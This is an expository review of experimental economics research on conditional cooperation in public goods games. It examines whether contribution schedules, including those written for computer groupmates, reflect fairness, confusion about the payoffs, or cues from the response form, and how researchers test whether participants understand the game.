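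The definitions depend on the shape of a schedule and hardly at all on the amounts in it. Someone who gives 5 tokens in the first eleven rows and 6 in the other ten counts as a conditional cooperator (the correlation is 0.87), as does someone who exactly matches what others give. A share of 62 per cent therefore measures how many people give more when others do, but is little guide to how much money they would sacrifice to be fair.

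### Why the schedules looked like proof of fairness

Fischbacher and colleagues called a rising schedule "an unambiguous measure" of a person's willingness to cooperate conditionally. Each row of the schedule specified what the others contributed, so players did not have to guess, and pessimism about the others could not be mistaken for selfishness. They also played only once, so nobody could gain by building a reputation. Because everyone had answered the control questions correctly, the experimenters assumed that the students understood the payoffs.

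A schedule can also distinguish motives that could lead to the same single contribution. Neither warm glow nor pure altruism depends on what the others give, so neither would produce a schedule that starts at zero and rises. In 2004, Fischbacher and Gächter reported that none of their participants would give anything if the others gave nothing. According to Cotten and colleagues, Fischbacher and Gächter took this as evidence against both motives, and also concluded that confusion explained at most 17.5 per cent of contributions in an ordinary game.

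Cotten and colleagues consider 17.5 per cent a minimum. A confused player who copies the others would also write a schedule that rises with their contributions, and Fischbacher and Gächter would class that player as a conditional cooperator. Asking for a schedule means players don't have to guess what the others will contribute, but it doesn't correct mistaken beliefs about the payoffs.

The table below compares the schedules that different players should write with people and with computers that earn nothing.

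| Player | Schedule with people | Schedule with computers |
|---|---|---|
| Selfish, understands the game | Zero in every row | Zero in every row |
| Strong pure altruist | 20 in every row | Zero in every row |
| Enjoys giving itself (warm glow) | The same in every row | Zero, or the same in every row if the feeling survives |
| Wants equal earnings, or repays kindness | Rises | Zero in every row |
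| Mistakes the game for an assurance game | Rises | Rises |
| Matches others out of habit | Rises | Rises |
| Writes what the form seems to ask for | Rises | Rises |

When groupmates are people, fairness and the explanations in the last three rows all lead to the same contribution schedules. Using computer groupmates should distinguish fairness from the other explanations, but it can't show whether a subject is making a mistake or following a habit.

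### The first schedules with computers

Two teams had people fill in contribution schedules for computer groupmates. In *The Source and Significance of Confusion in Public Goods Experiments*, Ferraro and Vossler had 40 people do this, in addition to the repeated game with matched twins. About half were conditional cooperators, much as in Zurich. Ferraro and Vossler argued that because confused players take cues from other people's behaviour, researchers can't reliably infer preferences from how players react to one another.

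Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West had 72 people do the same in Oxford in May 2012, and published the results in 2016 in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*. They reported that people divided into the usual types when playing with computers. People's behaviour with computers was correlated with their behaviour with humans in other games, and differences in how well they understood the way to maximise their income could explain both. They also reported that people who misunderstood the game cooperated more, and that participants could answer the standard control questions and still not understand the game.

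The last finding makes the ten correct answers in Zurich weaker evidence that the students understood the game. A student can work out what everyone earns from a given set of contributions without noticing that contributing nothing earns that student the most, whatever the others contribute.

We would expect the link between misunderstanding and cooperation if selfish people's mistakes can only raise their contributions. Generosity could also lead to misunderstanding, because people who mean to be generous have little need to find out which choice earns the most. But that would not explain why the same people give to computers.

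In *New experiments challenge economic game assumptions* (2016), a University of Oxford press release, Burton-Chellew said that many so-called conditional cooperators appeared "to think that being generous towards others will make them money". This is an easy mistake to make from the contribution table. A player who matches the others' contributions earns 20 tokens if they give nothing and 32 if they give everything, so the player's own gift and earnings rise together from row to row. The player would have to compare choices within a row to see that keeping everything would earn 44 when the others give everything.

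These experiments were so small that a moderate difference between responses to people and to computers could easily go unnoticed. If the true share of conditional cooperators is 50 per cent, a sample of 40 people will often show anything from 35 to 65 per cent. Both teams also compared their participants with those of earlier studies, because no participant had filled in schedules for both people and computers.

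### The same people with both kinds of groupmate

Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin (2022), in *The Strategy Method Risks Conflating Confusion with a Social Preference*, dealt with both problems by having 845 participants in Lausanne do that. They used Fischbacher and Gächter's instructions and control questions, changing them only where needed for the computer groupmates. Groups had four members, m was 0.4, and everyone had 20 units of money, worth about one Swiss franc in total. Participants were paid for both games.

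The computers each contributed a random amount from 0 to 20. The experimenters, whose laboratory forbids deception, told participants this, and also that only their own earnings would be affected. Before going on, participants had to click a button labelled "I understand that I am in a group with the computer only."

| | With people | With computers |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional cooperators | 76% | 69% |
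| Free riders | 10% | 17% |
| Other schedules | 15% | 15% |
| Matched the others' average exactly | 10% | 8% |
| Average contribution across all rows | 34% | 30% |

The shares of the first three types add up to slightly more than 100 per cent because of rounding. The conditional cooperators include the people who matched exactly. Both averages are percentages of the endowment. Participants contributed 89 per cent as much when grouped with computers as when grouped with people, and 83 per cent contributed something when grouped with computers.

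The differences between the two columns are small but statistically significant, so the Oxford press release's claim that people were "just as generous towards computers" was too strong. Even with computer groupmates, the share of conditional cooperators was higher than the average Thöni and Volk found with human groupmates.

Everyone played with both humans and computers, so the experimenters could also compare how each conditional cooperator treated the two. Of the 638 people who cooperated conditionally with humans, 550 did so with computers too. Only 61 gave the computers nothing, which is what someone who understood the game and cared about fairness should do. Of all participants, 65 per cent cooperated conditionally with both, 7 per cent did so only with humans, and 9 per cent gave nothing to either.

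These 61 people could account for most of the gap in average contributions. If they contributed 8 to 10 tokens on average across the rows with human groupmates, they alone would produce 0.6 to 0.7 tokens of the 0.8-token gap. This is our calculation, since the paper does not report their contributions separately. It suggests that a small group distinguished sharply between people and computers and that the rest, taken together, hardly did.

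The classification is strict, however. Someone who gave people 10 tokens on average and computers 2 would count as conditional with both if both schedules rose, although most of that person's giving might be kindness. Only 24 per cent of those who gave to people wrote the same 21 numbers for computers, so most changed at least one. The 7 per cent therefore covers only people whose schedules exactly match the theory of fairness, and the share with some concern for fairness could be larger.

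Participants could also have carried their answers over from one schedule to the other, which would make their responses to people and computers look more alike than they are. Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin varied the order to check. In their first study, 356 people filled in one schedule after the other without knowing that a second was coming, and in the other two studies the schedules appeared side by side. Between 62 and 73 per cent cooperated conditionally with the computers, whichever order they faced, including those who filled in the computer schedule first and so had no earlier answers to copy.

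Giving to computers was also much higher here, at 89 per cent of giving to people, than in the experiments that asked for ordinary contributions. Houser and Kurzban, Ferraro and colleagues, and Ferraro and Vossler all found a little over half. The participants and payoffs differed, so we can't be sure why, but the schedule itself may prompt people to respond to the computers.

### Pre-filled answers

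Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin tested how much the form mattered by changing what its boxes contained at the start. Most people saw empty boxes, but in the third study, 64 people started with a zero in every box and another 64 with 20 in every box. Participants could change these numbers, and the payoffs were the same.

Of the 64 people who started with zeros, 45 changed them to give something to the computers, even though this lost them money and benefited nobody. Thirty-seven of them wrote schedules that made them conditional cooperators. Of the 64 who started with 20s, only one changed them all to zero for the computers, while 81 per cent became conditional cooperators.

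People therefore moved towards a rising schedule from both directions, which is hard to put down to laziness. But 30 per cent of people gave nothing to the computers when the form started with zeros, compared with less than 2 per cent when it started with 20s. Effort may explain part of this difference. Leaving all the 20s in place costs 12 units, or about half a franc, if the schedule decides the payment, and a well-informed selfish person might not bother to type 21 zeros to save that. The experimenters also suggest that the defaults may have changed what people believed about the payoffs. Either way, the starting numbers had a large effect on the result, though they should be irrelevant to someone's sense of fairness.

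### Why people match computers

Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin think confusion is probably at least part of the explanation. Players who mistake the game for an assurance game would match computers' contributions as readily as people's. Copying is a less natural explanation in this experiment, because participants knew that the computers' choices were random and therefore uninformative. Burton-Chellew and Guérin also found that most of the people they asked directly about the payoffs were confused, which suggests that players misunderstand them.

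People may instead match out of habit, as some of Houser and Kurzban's players might have done. Wang, Li and Wang (2024), in *Confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior in public goods games*, thought that social norms might be the main reason people give to computers. Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin describe an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues in which people who said they had treated the computers "as if they were playing with humans" gave them more. Applying a social norm to computers out of habit would have this effect, but so would confusion, because a player who thinks the best choice depends on what groupmates contribute will respond to them whether they are people or computers.

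Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin reply that a habit that misfires with computers could equally misfire with strangers in a laboratory, whom the player will never meet again. This is a good objection to using schedules to measure how much people will pay to make strangers' earnings equal. It is weaker against the broader claim that people are cooperative, because a habit of matching might still come from, and support, real fairness in everyday life.

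Participants could also be trying to do what the experimenter seems to want. A form that asks how much you would contribute for each of 21 amounts the others might give suggests that the answers should differ. Someone about to write the same number 21 times might well wonder whether they had missed the point. The effect of the pre-filled numbers supports this explanation, since it shows that some people take cues from the form.

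Columbus and Böhm (2021), in *Norm shifts under the strategy method*, studied the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each earn more by refusing to cooperate but both do better if both cooperate. Given their beliefs about the other player, people were more selfish under the strategy method than when both players chose at the same time. The difference came entirely from conditional cooperators who expected little from the other player. They were more willing to cooperate when they merely expected the other player to refuse than when the form specified a refusal. This suggests that the form may make people match others more strictly, rather than simply making them more generous. In a public goods game, stricter matching would produce steeper schedules.

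The form can't fully explain the schedules, because they often correlate with what people contribute in the ordinary game. That correlation supports the method, but it does not favour fairness over confusion as an explanation, since someone who misunderstands the payoffs will probably do so in both games.

Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin point out that people told they are playing with computers may doubt it, but people told they are playing with humans may also suspect that they are playing with machines. An experimenter who uses distrust to explain giving to computers has to allow for it in the human game as well.

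They make a similar demand for consistency about the results as a whole. If the schedules for human and computer groupmates look the same, researchers should not treat a rising schedule as a considered choice with humans and a slip with computers. They ask whether anyone would have found the human results surprising if the computer experiments had come first. But two identical schedules can have different causes. A participant could match people because it is fair and match computers because the form seemed to call for it. Still, the computer schedules show that a rising schedule is not enough to establish that someone is fair-minded, because most people write one even when fairness cannot be the reason.

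Burton-Chellew, D'Amico and Guérin claim little more than this. They write that they are not ruling out social preferences, that confusion does not explain all behaviour in public goods games, and that the strategy method remains useful. Even so, their results bear on a proposal, described in the Oxford press release, to fit policy to the types found in each place, by publicising cooperation where conditional cooperators are common and punishing free riders elsewhere. If many of the conditional cooperators are confused, a survey of types would partly measure who understood the instructions.

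Some evidence suggests that conditional cooperators consider more than the contribution amounts they are shown. Fallucchi, Luccasen and Turocy (2022), in *The sophistication of conditional cooperators*, found that these participants match others' contributions only when doing so raises the group's total earnings. Someone who was just following the form would have no reason to check this.

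## What conditional cooperators respond to

Fallucchi and colleagues asked the same participants for contribution schedules under four sets of payoffs, so they could tell when people would match others' contributions. Under three of those sets, matching sometimes leaves everyone worse off. Other experimenters have kept the payoffs fixed and changed where the others' contributions come from, to find out which motive makes people match.

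### Payoffs that make matching wasteful

Fallucchi and colleagues recruited 148 people at the University of East Anglia, put them in groups of four and gave each person 20 tokens. In all four games, a token in the group account paid 40p to every member. In the Linear game a kept token paid £1, so a selfish player did best by giving nothing. In the other three games each additional kept token was worth less than the one before, so in equilibrium players gave some of their tokens but not all.

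| Game | Selfish player's best contribution |
|---|---|
| Linear | 0 |
| Dominant | 7, whatever the others give |
| Substitutes | 9 if the others give nothing, falling to 4 if they give everything |
| Complements | 4 if the others give nothing, rising to 11 if they give everything |

If the others give 2 tokens each in the Dominant game, a player who matches them gives 2 instead of 7, which costs the player 75p and each of the others £2. If the others give 15 each, matching costs the player £1.92 compared with giving 7, but earns each of the others £3.20. People who match because they have misread the game should match in both cases.

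The experimenters sorted participants by which of five simple patterns their schedules in the Linear game were closest to. Twenty-seven per cent were closest to matching the others' contributions exactly, and the experimenters called them strong conditional cooperators. In the Dominant game, the typical member of this group gave 7 tokens when the others gave 7 or fewer, and matched them above that. In the Substitutes game, the typical member's contribution fell from 9 tokens to 7 as the others gave more, and then rose with the others' contributions.

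Few participants contributed less than the selfish optimum. Fifteen did so in the Dominant game, 16 in Substitutes and 8 in Complements, and only four did so systematically in all three.

### Confusion, fairness and warm glow

These schedules are good evidence that strong conditional cooperators understood their own payoffs. Someone who mistakes the game for an assurance game, or copies others in the hope that they know best, would give 2 tokens when the others give 2. In the Dominant game, the seventh token earns the giver 3p and the eighth loses 3p. People who reliably gave seven tokens when the others gave little could presumably see that the eighth would lose them money. They also answered the control questions as quickly as selfish players did, in about 115 seconds on average.

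The screen labelled every token with what it would pay in each account. The results therefore show that people still match others when they can easily see what it costs them, but not that people who match in an ordinary experiment, without the labels, understand the cost equally well.

Warm glow does not fit the schedules. Someone who enjoys giving should give more than 7 tokens in the Dominant game even when the others give nothing. Warm glow could explain the results only if people took no pleasure in giving until the others gave 7, and the pleasure then grew quickly. Pure altruism does not fit the schedules either. By our calculation, a player who valued others' earnings at a quarter of their own would give 12 tokens whatever the others did.

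Fallucchi and colleagues also reject inequity aversion, the dislike of unequal earnings. If the others each give 2 tokens and a player gives 7, the player ends up £1.25 behind each of them, so someone who minds being behind should give less than 7. Suppose a player minds being behind and being ahead equally, and just enough to match the others up to 20 tokens. We calculate that this player would give only 4 tokens when the others gave nothing.

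But a player who minds only being ahead would write the same schedule as the strong conditional cooperators. This player has no reason to hold back when the others give little, and matches them when they give a lot. Fallucchi and colleagues prefer a very similar explanation. In their model, people feel psychological discomfort when they give less than the others' average, but none when they give more. The experiment can hardly separate this norm from a dislike of being ahead, because whoever gives less than the others usually earns more than them. It does count against the standard model of inequity aversion, which assumes that people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead.

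The schedules also do not show that these people care about the group's total earnings. A player who gives the selfish optimum or the others' average, whichever is higher, will never match wastefully in these games, and needs to know only their own payoffs and what the others gave.

### The other three quarters

The other participants were a mixed group. Thirty-two per cent were closest to giving nothing in the Linear game, and their typical schedule almost exactly matched the selfish optimum in the other three games. They seem to have understood the payoffs as well as the strong conditional cooperators did.

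Another 22 per cent were weak conditional cooperators, whose giving was closest to half of what the others gave. Their schedules varied widely in every game, and in the Dominant and Complements games these schedules did not differ significantly from those of the selfish players. About half of the people who gave less than the selfish optimum were in this group. Some members of the group may have a mild sense of fairness, while others may be selfish people who made mistakes in the Linear game, where mistakes look like generosity.

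About 15 per cent of participants gave roughly 10 tokens in all four games, whatever the others gave. They took 201 seconds on average to answer the control questions, and Fallucchi and colleagues suspect that they found the experiment hard to follow or were not paying attention. The remaining four people were closest to giving everything.

By the usual definition, 53 per cent of the participants were conditional cooperators, but only about half of them were in the strong group.

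The labelled tokens also seem to have changed what people gave in the unconditional decision. Conditional cooperators gave an average of 8.4 tokens in three earlier experiments by Fischbacher and colleagues, compared with 4.8 here. Of the people who wrote zero in every row of the schedule, 22 per cent gave something in the unconditional decision in the earlier experiments, but 6 per cent did so here. Fallucchi and colleagues suggest that selfish players realise that giving never pays when they fill in the 21 rows, after they have made their unconditional decision. The labels would have let them realise this sooner. The experiments took place years apart with different participants, so this comparison is only suggestive, but late realisation would explain why the free riders in Zurich gave 2 tokens on average.

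### Matching in other payoff settings

In *Social Preferences and the Variability of Conditional Cooperation* (2022; journal version 2026), Baader, Gächter and colleagues had online participants play eight versions of a sequential Prisoner's Dilemma with different payoffs. In this game, one player chooses whether to cooperate and the other then responds. Few people were conditional cooperators in all eight versions, cooperating if and only if the first player did, and most changed their strategy between games.

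People were more likely to return cooperation when they gained less by refusing, and when refusing did more harm to the first player. Random error could also produce this pattern, because people make costly mistakes less often. Baader and colleagues therefore ran a second study with 64 games, estimating error and concern for others separately for each participant. Most people placed a significantly positive value on the other player's earnings. This is evidence against pure error, though Cotten and colleagues obtained a positive altruism estimate even for people playing with computers.

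### Changing where the contributions come from

Katuščák and Miklánek (2022), in *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?*, tried to measure how much of the matching comes from reciprocity, inequality aversion and conformity (following what other people do). They thought the remainder was mostly confusion and anchoring (letting an irrelevant number influence a decision).

The experimenters recruited 192 students in Prague, put them in groups of four, gave each student 10 tokens and set m at 0.75. They later dropped one student because a technical problem had lost some of that student's answers. Before deciding, the students spent three minutes with an on-screen simulator that showed how changing any member's contribution affected everyone's earnings. After making an ordinary contribution, each student filled in four contribution schedules in random order. The groupmates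 were always people who kept their earnings, so students had no reason to wonder who benefited from their contributions. The schedules differed in how the experimenters set the groupmates' contributions and in what the number in each row meant.

| Groupmates' contributions | Number in each row | Motives that could cause matching | Extra tokens given per extra token in the row | Conditional cooperators |
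|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their own earlier choices | Their average | All four | 0.495 | 58% |
| Choices of three people outside the group | Their average | Conformity, inequality aversion, remainder | 0.492 | 56% |
| Random amounts | Their average | Inequality aversion, remainder | 0.440 | 53% |
| Random amounts | Average of three unrelated random numbers | Remainder only | 0.322 | 41% |

Each row of the table removes one motive, so the drop in matching from one row to the next measures that motive's share. Reciprocity accounts for 0.5 per cent of the matching, conformity for about 10 per cent and inequality aversion for 24 per cent. The remaining 65 per cent persisted when students could learn nothing about anyone from the number. The estimate for reciprocity could easily be due to chance, and the one for conformity is marginally significant.

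These figures are shares of the matching, not of the giving. A generous student had reason to give tokens in all four conditions, because groupmates always benefited, but no reason to give more when an unrelated number was higher. The share of students who gave the same positive amount in every row rose from 9 per cent in the ordinary condition to 17 per cent with the unrelated numbers.

### Whether the motives add up

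The shares are correct only if each motive adds a fixed amount to the matching regardless of which other motives are present, and this may not be true. For example, a student might have two reasons to match others, fairness and repaying kindness, with either one enough on its own. Removing the chance to repay kindness would not change that student's matching, so the method would attribute none of it to reciprocity. Another student might follow the printed number only when there is nothing better to go on. That student matches the unrelated number because of anchoring and real contributions because of fairness, but the method puts most or all of this matching in the remainder.

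Other mistakes would make the remainder too small. A student who mistakes the game for an assurance game will match groupmates' contributions even when they are random, but has no reason to match an unrelated number. Katuščák and Miklánek count this mistake as inequality aversion. They also count copying others to learn the best choice as conformity, although someone who does this is confused about the payoffs. We therefore can't treat the remainder as a measure of confusion, or the other shares as a measure of fairness.

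Students may also have failed to notice that the number had become irrelevant. Those who saw the unrelated numbers before any other schedule matched them even more strongly, so they were not just repeating earlier answers, but they could still have misread the instructions. Katuščák and Miklánek therefore reran the ordinary and unrelated-number conditions with 60 new people in each. The new instructions described separate computers for the contributions and the printed numbers, and said that the two were not connected. Participants also took a quiz.

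The remainder was then 59 per cent, and 45 per cent among those who answered every question about the schedule correctly. The second figure comes from only 89 people and is consistent with anything from about 20 to 70 per cent. Still, 29 per cent of the people who passed the quiz in the unrelated-number condition were conditional cooperators, even though they had just shown they understood the instructions.

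The size of m may matter too. Katuščák and Miklánek chose a high return, 0.75, so that they would have many conditional cooperators to study. At that return, contributing a token costs the giver only a quarter of a token, and giving all ten costs about one euro, so students lost little by following a meaningless number. A student who valued others' earnings about a ninth as much as their own would be indifferent between all possible contributions, and might as well use the number to choose one.

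Earlier studies that tried to separate the motives reached different conclusions about reciprocity. Katuščák and Miklánek report that Bardsley and Sausgruber attributed two thirds of the combined effect of reciprocity and conformity in their experiment to reciprocity, but think the experiment's design understated conformity. Ashley, Ball and Eckel reanalysed two classic public goods experiments and, like Katuščák and Miklánek, found support for inequality aversion but little for reciprocity.

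### Doing what the experimenter seems to want

Some students may have matched the unrelated numbers because they thought the experimenter expected it. Using other researchers' estimates of how much such expectations affect behaviour, Katuščák and Miklánek calculated that this could explain at most 22 per cent of the matching in that condition.

Their later work suggests a larger effect. In *De-biasing the Measurement of Conditional Cooperation*, Katuščák and Miklánek (2025) added "exit options" to the strategy method to reduce the pressure to do what the experimenter seems to want. In a standard setting, this cut the proportion of conditional cooperators by almost 40 per cent. Applied to Thöni and Volk's average of 62 per cent, the same reduction would leave a little under 40 per cent of participants as conditional cooperators. Katuščák and Miklánek recommend including the exit options whenever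 researchers measure conditional cooperation.

Fallucchi and colleagues thought that their design ruled out experimenter demand as an explanation for strong conditional cooperators. In the Substitutes and Complements games, even selfish players should give different answers in different rows, so people who thought they were expected to vary their answers could do so without matching anyone. But participants who thought the experimenter wanted them to follow the others could still have done so wherever it was not obviously wasteful.

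### Comparison with computer groupmates

In the 845-person study, 86 per cent of those who cooperated conditionally with people also did so with computers. In Katuščák and Miklánek's Prague experiment, only 60 per cent of conditional cooperators still matched when the numbers were unrelated to anyone's contribution. These results are consistent because a computer's contribution is still a groupmate's contribution. Someone who matches out of habit, or mistakes the game for an assurance game, can respond to it but not to an unrelated number. We would therefore expect more people to match computers than to match unrelated numbers.

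The other 40 per cent of Prague's conditional cooperators made up 23 per cent of all participants, close to the 27 per cent whom Fallucchi and colleagues classed as strong. Both experiments suggest that roughly a quarter of people match others deliberately. But some of the Prague students probably changed type by chance, since 13 per cent of conditional cooperators had already stopped matching when the contributions came from people outside the group.

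Fallucchi and colleagues' result is harder to reconcile with the computer experiments. People who match only to help the group should give computers nothing. If a quarter of people were like this, about a quarter of the 845-person study's participants should have matched people and given computers nothing, but only 7 per cent did. The labelled tokens may have helped more people than usual understand the game. Alternatively, many strong conditional cooperators may follow a rule against giving less than their groupmates, without considering whether anyone benefits. They would then avoid obvious waste in Fallucchi and colleagues' games and understand what each token cost them, but still match a computer.

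## Measuring whether players understand the payoffs

Fallucchi and colleagues inferred from people's contributions that strong conditional cooperators understood what each token cost them. Experimenters can also ask players how choices determine earnings. The share who answer correctly varies widely with what the experimenters ask and when.

### Game-form recognition

Economists began taking this kind of misunderstanding seriously partly because of a guessing game. Two people each choose a number from 0 to 100, and the one whose number is closer to two thirds of the average wins. If they choose 20 and 50, the average is 35, two thirds of that is about 23.3, and 20 wins. With only two players, the lower number always wins, so zero is a weakly dominant strategy, meaning it never does worse than any other choice and sometimes does better.

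Few people see this. In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games* (2025), only 16 of 72 participants chose zero in either of two such games. Researchers had taken earlier failures as a sign that people are fundamentally unable to think strategically. In *The control of game form recognition in experiments* (2008), Chou, McConnell and colleagues suspected that the instructions were the problem. They presented the game in several ways, and some participants failed to recognise it in its abstract form. When the experimenters recast it as a simple equivalent game in a familiar setting, people did choose the weakly dominant strategy.

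Chou and colleagues concluded that many participants had not recognized the "game form", the relationships between choices, outcomes and payoffs. A familiar setting may suggest the right answer to people who haven't reasoned it out, so the experiment is better evidence that the abstract instructions failed than that people are good strategists.

Cason and Plott argued in 2014 that a failure of game-form recognition can look like a preference. They studied the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, which economists use to find out what an object is worth to its owner. The owner states the lowest price they would accept, and the experimenter then draws a price at random. If the drawn price is higher, the owner sells at that price. Otherwise the owner keeps the object. The owner does best by stating what the object is worth to them.

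Suppose the object is a card that the experimenter will exchange for $2, and the random price is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $4. An owner who states $2 earns $2.50 on average, while one who states $3 earns about $2.38 because they miss the profitable sales between $2 and $3. But an owner who wrongly thinks they will receive the price they state would think it best to ask for $3. We can tell that this is a mistake only because we know the card is worth $2. If the object were a mug, an economist would conclude that the owner valued it at $3.

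In *Failure of the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak mechanism in inexperienced subjects*, Bull, Courty and colleagues (2019) broadly replicated Cason and Plott's results, which they say fit the hypothesis that a significant proportion of people make this mistake.

The mistake alone is unlikely to explain the endowment effect, people's tendency to demand more for something they own than they would pay to get it. It could produce such a gap, because sellers who expect to receive the price they state will ask for too much, and buyers who expect to pay the price they state will offer too little. But *Game Form Misconceptions Do Not Explain the Endowment Effect* (2014) found that the effect was still robust among participants who understood the task, meaning those who priced a known sum of money correctly and could calculate what their choices would earn.

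Katuščák and Miklánek describe confusion in public goods games as imperfect game-form recognition, and the same test applies. If people who understand the payoffs still give, confusion cannot explain all giving. The test's reliability depends on how well its questions identify who understands.

### Four kinds of question

Isler, Maule and Starmer, whose experiment we describe below, put players in groups of four, gave each player 40 pence and set m at 0.5. A player in that game can earn the following amounts.

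| Each of the other three gives | Player keeps all 40p | Player gives all 40p |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40p | 20p |
| 20p | 70p | 50p |
| 40p | 100p | 80p |

A payoff question gives everyone's contributions and asks what a player earns. An own-best question asks which contribution earns the player the most, and a group-best question asks which earns the group the most. A dependence question asks whether the player's own best contribution depends on what the others give.

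A player can answer payoff questions correctly and still get the dependence question wrong. Suppose a player calculates that everyone earns 40p if nobody gives and 80p if everybody gives everything. The player can still make the assurance-game mistake and decide to match the others, because no payoff question requires comparing giving with keeping while the others' contributions stay the same. That comparison shows that keeping the money always earns 20p more. Cotten and colleagues report that the vast majority of their participants could do the payoff calculations, but many could not find the dominant strategy.

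Own-best questions can miss the same mistake. In a focus group after one of Ferraro and Vossler's experiments, many participants described something like an assurance game, calling it "risky" to give everything because the others might hold back. Cotten and colleagues note that people who think this way often answer "zero" to an own-best question, and so pass, although they might still contribute more when they expect others to give.

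A player may also think that the others will respond to their contribution within the same round. Strømland and colleagues point out that this player can still answer an own-best question correctly if it states what the others have given, because the player can no longer influence those contributions. The same player would get the dependence question wrong, as 74 per cent of participants did in Wang and colleagues' second study. Wang and colleagues dispute that the question is relevant.

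Group-best questions are much easier than own-best questions. Cotten and colleagues asked everyone who had played with people a group-best question, and all of them correctly said that the group earns most if each player gives all 25 tokens. In *Is intuition really cooperative?*, Isler, Maule and Starmer (2018) gave some participants ten seconds to answer each question and paid nothing for late answers. Seventy-eight per cent answered the group-best question in time, but only 62 per cent did so for the own-best question.

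Many players therefore know what is good for the group without knowing that it is bad for them, and we could easily mistake them for deliberate cooperators. The reverse mistake also happens. Someone who doesn't realise that giving helps the group may keep everything and look selfish. Fosgaard and Wengström (2024), in *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, recommend testing players on both sides of the dilemma, because the answers show which way people err.

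### How many people get it wrong

Ferraro, Vossler and Cotten asked their own-best question after the game. Cotten and colleagues' version began, "If all you cared about was making as much money as possible for yourself". It also reminded participants that they might not have cared about this, so generous people could answer "zero" without contradicting what they had done. A correct answer earned $1.50. Thirteen of the 53 participants (25 per cent) answered incorrectly. In Ferraro and Vossler's repeated game, 30 per cent did.

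Cotten and colleagues consider these figures lower bounds, partly because some people may work out the answer only when they hear the question. In the focus group, only about a quarter of participants found the dominant strategy, giving nothing, by reading the instructions. If that group was typical, about three quarters of players started the game without knowing this strategy, but only 30 per cent still didn't know it when asked at the end. This is hard to reconcile with Ferraro and Vossler's conclusion that confusion does not fade with repetition, unless many people worked out the answer when they were asked.

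Fosgaard, Hansen and Wengström (2017), in *Framing and Misperception in Public Good Experiments*, ran a much larger study, with 2,042 participants. Everyone had to answer some quiz questions correctly before the game, and they also took a paid six-item test of whether they knew the best choice for themselves and the best choice for the group. According to Strømland and colleagues, about 40 per cent got the best choice for themselves wrong.

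Fosgaard and colleagues also varied the wording, asking some participants how much to give to the group account, as in the usual game, and others how much to take from it. The payoffs were the same, but the share of people who misunderstood them differed substantially between versions. Fosgaard and Wengström mention a related result from Ferraro and Vossler's experiments, in which people playing with computers gave less when the instructions called contributions "donations" rather than "investments". A player who is unsure of the payoffs could reasonably take "invest" as a hint that the money will grow.

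Isler and colleagues tested whether better instructions help. They recruited 935 people in the United Kingdom, who played a single round online and then answered questions for 20p each. The experimenters counted participants as having understood the game if they answered both the own-best and the group-best question correctly. They assigned participants at random to one of three sets of instructions:

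| Instructions | What participants saw | Understood the game |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 202 words, ending with two examples | 43.3% |
| Long | 730 words, with formulas and worked calculations | 31.8% |
| Tool | The short text, with an on-screen earnings calculator in place of the examples | 51.4% |

The long instructions, modelled on those economists use in the laboratory, made understanding worse. People reading at home for under two pounds may skim 730 words that a student in a laboratory would read carefully, so the result may not hold there. But nearly half the participants failed even with the calculator.

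The next table compares these results with others, in order of the share who failed.

| Experiment | What participants had to know | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Andreoni | Own best choice, in two hypothetical situations | 5% |
| Cotten and colleagues | Own best choice | 25% |
| Ferraro and Vossler | Own best choice | 30% |
| Later project with 21 laboratories, repeating Rand, Greene and Nowak's test | Own and group's best choice | 36% |
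| Fosgaard and colleagues | Own best choice | About 40% |
| Rand, Greene and Nowak, sixth study | Own and group's best choice | 46% |
| Isler and colleagues, three sets of instructions | Own and group's best choice | 49–68% |
| Wang and colleagues, second study | Whether own best choice depends on others | 74% |

People are more likely to fail a test of understanding if it requires two correct answers, or if it asks whether their best choice depends on what others contribute. Experience probably matters too. Andreoni's students had played ten rounds and seen their earnings after each one, whereas Isler's participants had made a single decision in seconds. We therefore can't average these figures into a general rate of confusion.

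Asking people whether they understood gives far lower estimates of confusion than any of these tests except Andreoni's. In *Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation*, for example, 2.8 per cent reported a problem.

### Whether people who misunderstand give more

If most giving comes from mistakes, people who fail these tests should give more than people who pass. Burton-Chellew, El Mouden and West found this pattern in *Conditional cooperation and confusion in public-goods experiments*, but Isler and colleagues did not. Their participants gave similar amounts whether or not they understood the game, whichever instructions they read. Even participants who had to think before deciding gave more than half of their money on average.

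People who could say that giving nothing pays best seem to have given about as much as everyone else, which is some of the better evidence for kindness. But the comparison is imprecise. Among those who read the short instructions, Isler and colleagues' estimate is consistent with those who understood having given much less than the others, or somewhat more. The experimenters also asked the questions after the decision, so some of those who passed may not have known the answer when they gave.

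Isler and colleagues partly addressed this second problem by giving some participants only ten seconds per question and making others wait at least ten seconds before answering. If people often worked out the payoffs while answering, those with more time should have scored higher. The participants who had to wait spent 28.5 seconds per question on average, compared with 9.9 seconds for the hurried group, but the two groups' scores did not differ significantly. But even hurried participants may learn something from hearing the question.

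Isler and colleagues also asked whether misunderstanding could explain why hurried people sometimes give more. With the short instructions, participants who had to decide within ten seconds gave about 7 percentage points more than those who had to wait. If time pressure raised giving by making people careless, we might expect the effect mainly among people who didn't understand the game. The effect was significant only among those who did, but the estimates for the two groups are so uncertain that the difference between them could easily be chance. Time pressure had no significant effect with the long instructions or the calculator.

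Strømland and colleagues report that the mix of conditional cooperators, free riders and other types in Fosgaard and colleagues' experiment depended substantially on whether people had misunderstood the payoffs. That experiment had 2,042 participants, enough to detect differences that smaller experiments would miss.

### How a test can change the result

Asking questions after the game, as Cotten and colleagues did, can't affect how people play, but it measures what they know after playing the game and hearing the question. Asking before the game may teach players something they would not otherwise have known.

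An experiment on a different task suggests how large this effect can be. In *On the robustness of social norm elicitation*, participants were told to rate how appropriate various actions were by predicting what most people would say, rather than giving their own opinion. When asked only at the end, 52 per cent of participants correctly recalled the task and 44 per cent correctly said what their payment depended on. When they were also asked during the instructions, both figures rose to 69 per cent at the end. Some of the improvement may be memory, since people had already seen the questions, but the higher figures would still overstate how well people understand the task without such questions.

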